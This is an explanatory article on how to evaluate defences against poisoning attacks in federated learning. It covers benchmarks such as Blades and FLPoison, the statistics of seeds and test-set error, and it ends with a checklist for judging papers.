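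Small examples with known answers catch some of these errors before any training. In one example from the *ByzFL* paper, three honest clients send 1, 4 and 7 for the first parameter, and a malicious client sends −4, the negative of their average. A trimmed mean that discards the lowest and highest values should return (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. After a few checks like this, a researcher should reproduce one clean result and one attacked result from the original paper, as Khan and colleagues did when they rewrote FedRecover.

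Even the name of the training method can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some studies claim to use FedAvg but actually use FedOpt, in which clients send changes and the server applies its own learning rate. With equal weights and a server learning rate of 1, the two give the same global model:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i = w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - w)$$

Median, trimmed mean and Krum don't depend on the choice either, because subtracting the same $w$ from every client's model changes neither the order of the values nor the distances between them. Norm bounding and FLTrust do depend on it, because they use an update's length or direction. If a server applied them to whole models, every client would look nearly identical because all the models contain the same $w$.

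Tuning can move results further than the choice of defence. In *Blades*, a benchmark of untargeted attacks, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Blades*, trained models on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next. The attack was ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), in which malicious clients shift each parameter by a limited number of standard deviations from the honest average. With 20% malicious clients, the accuracies in percent were:

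| Rule | No momentum | Momentum on the server | Momentum on the clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 73.50 | 59.92 | 85.88 |
| Trimmed mean | 66.69 | 41.32 | 81.72 |
| Median | 27.85 | 14.29 | 52.22 |
| ClippedClustering | 73.19 | 41.52 | 83.06 |

The trimmed mean defence scores 41%, 67% or 82% depending on a setting unrelated to trimming. If a paper used client momentum with its own defence but copied the baseline result from an experiment without momentum, momentum alone could account for a 15-point gain.

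Trying more settings for one defence than for another also biases a comparison. Suppose 20 configurations of a new defence are equally good, and the error rate of a single run varies with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a researcher runs each configuration once, the lowest error rate will be about 0.037 below the average by chance, an advantage that a rival run only once with its published settings does not have.

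### Leaderboards

Leaderboards can group results that are not directly comparable. In Wizwand's table for Byzantine-robust federated learning, undefended FedAvg leads on MNIST because that row uses clean error. Another row ranks methods by a quantity labelled "Max Byzantine", and CIFAR-10 has separate "val" and "test" entries with different leaders.

A separate MNIST table, Wizwand's *Federated Learning Image Classification on MNIST (test)*, does include attacks but mixes them in a single ranking. These four rows follow one another:

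| Method | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FLDetector with FedAvg | OPT | 23% |
| FedAvg | OPT | 21% |
| FedAvg | Gaussian | 18% |
| FLDetector with FedAvg | Gaussian | 15% |

FLDetector appears both above and below FedAvg, which is easier to understand when comparing rows with the same attack. FLDetector is 2 points ahead under OPT and 3 points behind under Gaussian noise.

The Attack Arena ranks rules by their worst accuracy across all attacks, which is a much better basis for choosing a defence. Of the five rules at the top of that page, FedAvg comes fourth with 9.8% and ArKrum fifth with 9.6%. Both are at chance level, so their order is not meaningful. A model whose parameters have turned into NaNs would typically label every image a zero, and since 980 of MNIST's 10,000 test images are zeros, it would score exactly 9.8%. FedAvg's score may therefore come from numerical failure, and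 checking the saved models would show whether it does.

### What shared software settles

If all researchers ran their defences in the same software, many of these differences would disappear. Four packages cover different parts of the problem:

| | Blades | FLPoison | ByzFL | BackFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | HAR, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | MNIST in its examples | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, FEMNIST, Sentiment140, Reddit |
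| Attacks | 6 untargeted | 15 of both kinds | 4, two of them also in optimised versions | 14 targeted |
| Defences | 6 | 17 | 10 rules and 4 preparatory steps | 17 |
| Sensor readings | yes | no | not in its examples | no |
| Text | no | no | not in its examples | yes |

None of them covers all five datasets. Blades can import data from LEAF, so adding Shakespeare to Blades may be the easiest way to cover all five, although this would still require a language model and a perplexity score.

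Li, Ngai and colleagues ran about 1,500 trials with up to 40% malicious clients. On Fashion-MNIST, sign flipping, in which malicious clients train in the wrong direction, had little effect when clients took one gradient step per round, even with 30% malicious clients. When clients took 20 steps, 15% was enough to break four of the six aggregation rules. The ALIE and Min-Max attacks, by contrast, were weaker when clients took more steps. DnC, a defence that removes the updates lying farthest out along the direction of greatest variation, had looked strong in its original one-step tests, but with 20 steps it failed on Fashion-MNIST with only 5% malicious clients.

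They also found that four of the six rules failed under random noise on Fashion-MNIST with 10% malicious clients because the honest clients' own gradients grew out of control after the attack. Limiting the gradients' size, or adding layers that rescale signals inside the network, made training stable again. The same mechanism could explain why noise ruined the default MNIST model in the FoundationFL tests but not the other versions, though nobody has checked.

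FLPoison allows a broader comparison, with 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training methods and two levels of unevenness, or 2,040 settings in all. The table shows average accuracy in percent under the eight attacks that manipulate updates directly.

| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 |
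| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 |

Krum and trimmed mean do worse than no defence on MNIST and better than no defence on CIFAR-10. Using shared code isn't enough to explain this reversal, because the model also changes with the dataset, from a small network to ResNet-18. FLTrust performs best on both datasets, helped by clean server data drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. Zhang and colleagues found that hardly any defences were robust when data were unevenly distributed across clients.

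Using the same attack code on two datasets doesn't guarantee an equally hard test. Averaged over the defences, ALIE lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to the formula that sets the attack's strength, $z$, in standard deviations. The formula uses only the number of clients, $n$, and the number of malicious ones, $f$:

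$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the usual set-up for MNIST, the right-hand side is 49/80 and $z$ is 0.29. With six out of 30, as in HAR, the right-hand side is 14/24 and $z$ is 0.21. The attack is about a quarter weaker on HAR at the same malicious share, only because HAR has fewer clients.

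*ByzFL* includes an optimised version of ALIE that avoids this problem. It tries a range of attack strengths on the current updates and keeps the one that moves the server's result farthest from the honest average. This tunes the attack in the same way on every dataset, instead of using a fixed strength that happens to suit one of them.

*ByzFL* also has its own summary score. It takes the highest test accuracy reached during training under each attack, then reports the lowest of these values. Taking the lowest suits a security test, but using best-round accuracies can hide a late collapse. If one attack lets accuracy reach 94% before it falls to 10%, and another holds it at 85% throughout, the score is 85%, whereas last-round accuracies would give 10%.

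Some gaps remain even within a single package. FoolsGold has no results on CIFAR-10 in FLPoison because its settings didn't carry over and the runs ended in errors. Some defences also needed a lower learning rate than others on uneven data. A missing result like FoolsGold's is still informative, because if a defence runs on only one dataset, its results can't support a claim about several.

A reconstruction of a 500-cell benchmark from August 2026 comes closer to a fully crossed design, with five aggregation rules, five datasets, five model architectures and four conditions. Each rule appears in 100 cells, so a reader can compare any two rules in 100 matched pairs. But the benchmark uses only one seed, so each cell has one run, and some cells have incomplete logs. Averages over many cells are therefore more informative than any single cell, where a surprising score could come from an unlucky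 run.

### How large a difference has to be

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different error rate. If the true error rate is $E$ and the $N$ test examples are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{E(1-E)}{N}}$$

At an error rate of 0.05, the standard error is 0.0022 for MNIST's 10,000 test images and 0.0043 for about 2,570 HAR records. The 95% margins of error are about twice as large, at 0.004 and 0.008.

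Wizwand ranks FoundationFL with median first on HAR, at a 4.4% error rate. A method with a 4.5% error rate would make fewer than three more mistakes on 2,570 records, a difference of about a quarter of a standard error.

A difference of 0.01 on HAR is a closer call. Suppose one defence makes 129 mistakes and another makes 154. Since both face the same records, only the records on which they disagree matter. If $b$ records are wrong only under the first defence and $c$ only under the second, the standard error of the difference is approximately

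$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{N}$$

If the defences share 100 mistakes, then $b = 29$ and $c = 54$. The standard error is 0.0035, and the difference is 2.7 times as large. If they share 30 mistakes, then $b = 99$ and $c = 124$. The standard error is 0.0058, and the difference is 1.7 times as large. Published error rates alone don't distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to release each model's predictions.

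However, HAR's records aren't independent. Neighbouring windows overlap, and a model that misclassifies one person's walk will probably do so repeatedly. With about 86 test records per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between mistakes on the same person, the variance grows by a factor of roughly $1 + 85\rho$. Even a correlation of 0.02 raises the standard error of a single error rate from 0.0043 to about 0.007, so a difference of 0.01 may be too small to support a claim about people in general.

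The problem remains even with larger test sets. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) reports 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for its defence under attack, compared with 71.4% for the strongest rival that also works without a central server. The gap is 1.9 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. The paper rightly describes this as a modest numerical advantage and doesn't claim statistical significance, since it reports only one estimate per method.

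### Variation between runs

Training the same system again usually changes its score. Researchers can repeat a run by setting a seed, the number that starts the software's random number generators. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) uses a seed to fix the division of data, the choice of clients in each round, the order of training examples and the model's starting parameters.

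Two defences should use the same list of seeds, because some seeds are harder than others. Take these invented error rates:

| Seed | Defence A | Defence B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The average difference is 0.014. Treating the ten runs as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.013, so B's lead looks like noise. Pairing the runs by seed reduces the standard error to 0.0025, because B leads by a similar amount on every seed.

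Pairing breaks easily. If client selection and the defence share a random number generator, and one defence makes more draws than the other, the server will select different clients in the two runs from then on. Using separate generators for the data split, client selection and defence prevents this.

Five seeds are also too few for a simple test of consistency to give a p-value below 0.05. The test calculates how often differences this consistent would arise if each one were equally likely to favour either defence. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs, and in two of them every difference favours the same defence, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.063. A result below 0.05 needs at least six pairs. In *FUSE* (2026), which tests a defence on images and news text, only four seeds completed all the attacks on the text task, so the p-value could not fall below 0.125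 even though the defence led by 13 points. A t-test can give lower values with fewer runs, but only by assuming that the differences are normally distributed, which is doubtful when some runs collapse.

*When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of defences for network intrusion detection systems, shows that results from only a few seeds can be misleading. A pilot with three seeds found a large, significant difference on one dataset that disappeared with six seeds. On another test, the attack success rate against one defence rose from 0.36 to 0.48 after the extra runs. In the harder tests, the spread between seeds was 0.10 to 0.31, so an average of six runs would still have a standard error of 0.04 to 0.13.

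A rough formula for the number of paired seeds needed to detect a difference of $\delta$ four times out of five is

$$n \approx 7.8\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. If $s$ is 0.02, a difference of 0.02 takes about eight seeds and a difference of 0.01 takes about 31. A few pilot runs can supply $s$, but they shouldn't count towards the final result.

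Running more seeds doesn't reduce the sampling error of the test set, because every run is tested on the same images. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2026) therefore describes its confidence intervals as conditional on fixed test images. The intervals cover variation from retraining the models, but not the added variation from collecting a new test set.

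### A procedure for comparing datasets

In the FoundationFL tests, the Trim attack raised trimmed mean's error rate by 0.21 on MNIST and 0.19 on HAR. Because the models, client numbers and splits also differed, these results alone don't show whether digits are easier to poison than sensor readings.

A claim about robustness needs to be specific enough that results could contradict it. "Trimmed mean is robust across data types" is too vague. A testable claim would be "Under the Trim attack, trimmed mean loses more accuracy on MNIST than on HAR with the same model, number of clients and amount of data."

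**Researchers can vary one factor at a time or cross the factors.** Logistic regression and a small fully connected network can both handle MNIST and HAR. Researchers can divide each dataset among 30 clients and use only about 7,720 MNIST training images to match HAR. MNIST has no equivalent of HAR's natural split, so the main comparison could use an IID split on both datasets, with HAR's natural split as an additional test.

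Crossing two datasets with two models might give these invented figures for damage:

| | Logistic regression | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| HAR | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Poisoning does more damage on HAR than on MNIST with logistic regression, but slightly more on MNIST with the network. A researcher who switched MNIST to logistic regression and then changed the dataset would see only the first result and might conclude that sensor readings are easier to poison. Varying one factor at a time takes fewer experiments, but it assumes that the effect of the dataset doesn't depend on the model.

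**Run clean, undefended and defended systems with the same seeds.** Plain averaging under the same attacks shows whether there was any damage to prevent. Seeds can pair two defences on one dataset, but they can't pair MNIST with HAR, where the same seed produces unrelated splits and models. The standard error of a difference between datasets therefore combines the errors from both:

$$SE = \sqrt{SE_{\text{MNIST}}^2 + SE_{\text{HAR}}^2}$$

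If the damage on each dataset has a standard error of 0.01, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.014, so the observed gap of 0.02 would be inconclusive.

**Defences should be tuned equally.** *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* provides a useful model. The researchers tried six configurations of every method and scored them on validation data, using a seed reserved for tuning. They then fixed the chosen settings and ran the main comparison with 20 new seeds, including an attack not used for tuning, Min-Max. Some of the chosen settings were at the edge of the range tried, so a wider search might have helped, and the researchers added further comparisons for this reason.

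Including the tuning seed in the reported results would favour the configuration chosen with it. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) picked some of its best configurations using seed 42, then reported averages over seeds 42, 43 and 44, and acknowledged a mild bias. A lucky advantage of 0.03 on seed 42 would add 0.01 to the three-seed average.

**Sweep the malicious share.** A test with 20% malicious clients gives one point on a curve, and the order of the defences can change along it. On CIFAR-10 under ALIE without momentum, Li, Ngai and colleagues measured these accuracies in percent:

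| Malicious share | Trimmed mean | ClippedClustering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.98 | 85.76 |
| 15% | 79.98 | 82.25 |
| 20% | 66.69 | 73.19 |

The two tie at 10%, but ClippedClustering leads by 6.5 points at 20%.

Larger shares of malicious clients may exceed what an aggregation rule is designed to handle. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients on MNIST from five to 24 out of 50, and Krum's average accuracy fell by about 35%, while FLTrust and DnC lost about 1%. Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so with 50 clients its guarantee covers at most 23 malicious clients. Bulyan requires $n \geq 4f + 3$, which allows at most 11. A plot of the results should mark these limits so that readers can tell whether a rule failed within or outside its stated range.

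Adding malicious clients is also better than converting honest ones. If 12 of HAR's 30 people become malicious, the model loses 40% of its honest training data, and part of the damage will come from that loss. Adding 20 malicious clients to the 30 honest ones gives the same 40% malicious share without removing any honest data.

Papers should report clean and attacked error rates for every seed before any normalised scores, so that readers can calculate whichever measure of damage they prefer. Readers can't recover these rates from the share of accuracy lost alone. Papers should also define how they score the worst attack. Suppose two attacks give accuracies of 90% and 60% with one seed, and 60% and 90% with another. Each attack averages 75%, so the worst average is 75%. But taking the worst result for each seed and then averaging gives 60%. *FUSE* uses the second calculation, which measures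 the damage when the attacker can pick the most harmful attack for each run.

**Conclusions should cover only the conditions tested.** The example takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 9 × 10 = 720 runs: two datasets, two models, two aggregation rules (plain averaging and trimmed mean), nine attack settings (two attacks at four shares of malicious clients, plus a clean run), and ten seeds. That is about half the size of the Blades study, and the models are small. The results could show that trimmed mean loses more accuracy on these digits than on these sensor readings, but not that images in general are easier to poison than sensor data, because the example includes only one dataset of each kind.

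Including Shakespeare makes comparison harder because no model here suits both text and images without changes. A claim about all five datasets may have to be about how the defences rank rather than the amount of damage. Even a consistent ranking can arise by chance. If two defences were equally good and each dataset were an independent coin toss between them, one of them would win on all five in 1 case out of 16. In practice this should happen more often, because three of the datasets contain small images in ten classes and their results are probably not independent.

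When a paper makes several comparisons, some will look significant by chance. The Holm correction, which the penalty-gradient experiments also used, sorts the p-values and applies the strictest threshold to the smallest. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. Only the first result is significant, because the procedure stops when the second fails and never tests the third. With six seeds, the smallest p-value a sign test can produce is 0.031, which is above even the first threshold.

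### A checklist for judging a paper

- What changes along with the dataset: the model, the split, the number of clients, the number of rounds?
- Does the paper give clean and attacked scores for the same system, and for plain averaging under the same attacks?
- Did the researchers rerun the rival defences, and do the results match the original papers?
- Did every defence get the same amount of tuning, on data and seeds that the final test didn't reuse?
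- Do the attacks include one designed against the new defence, and does their strength suit each dataset?
- How many malicious shares did the researchers test, and do any exceed a rule's stated limit?
- How many seeds did they use, and what happened to runs that failed or left incomplete logs?
- Is the gap larger than both the sampling error and the variation between runs?
- Does the conclusion mention any dataset, attack or kind of client that the experiments left out?
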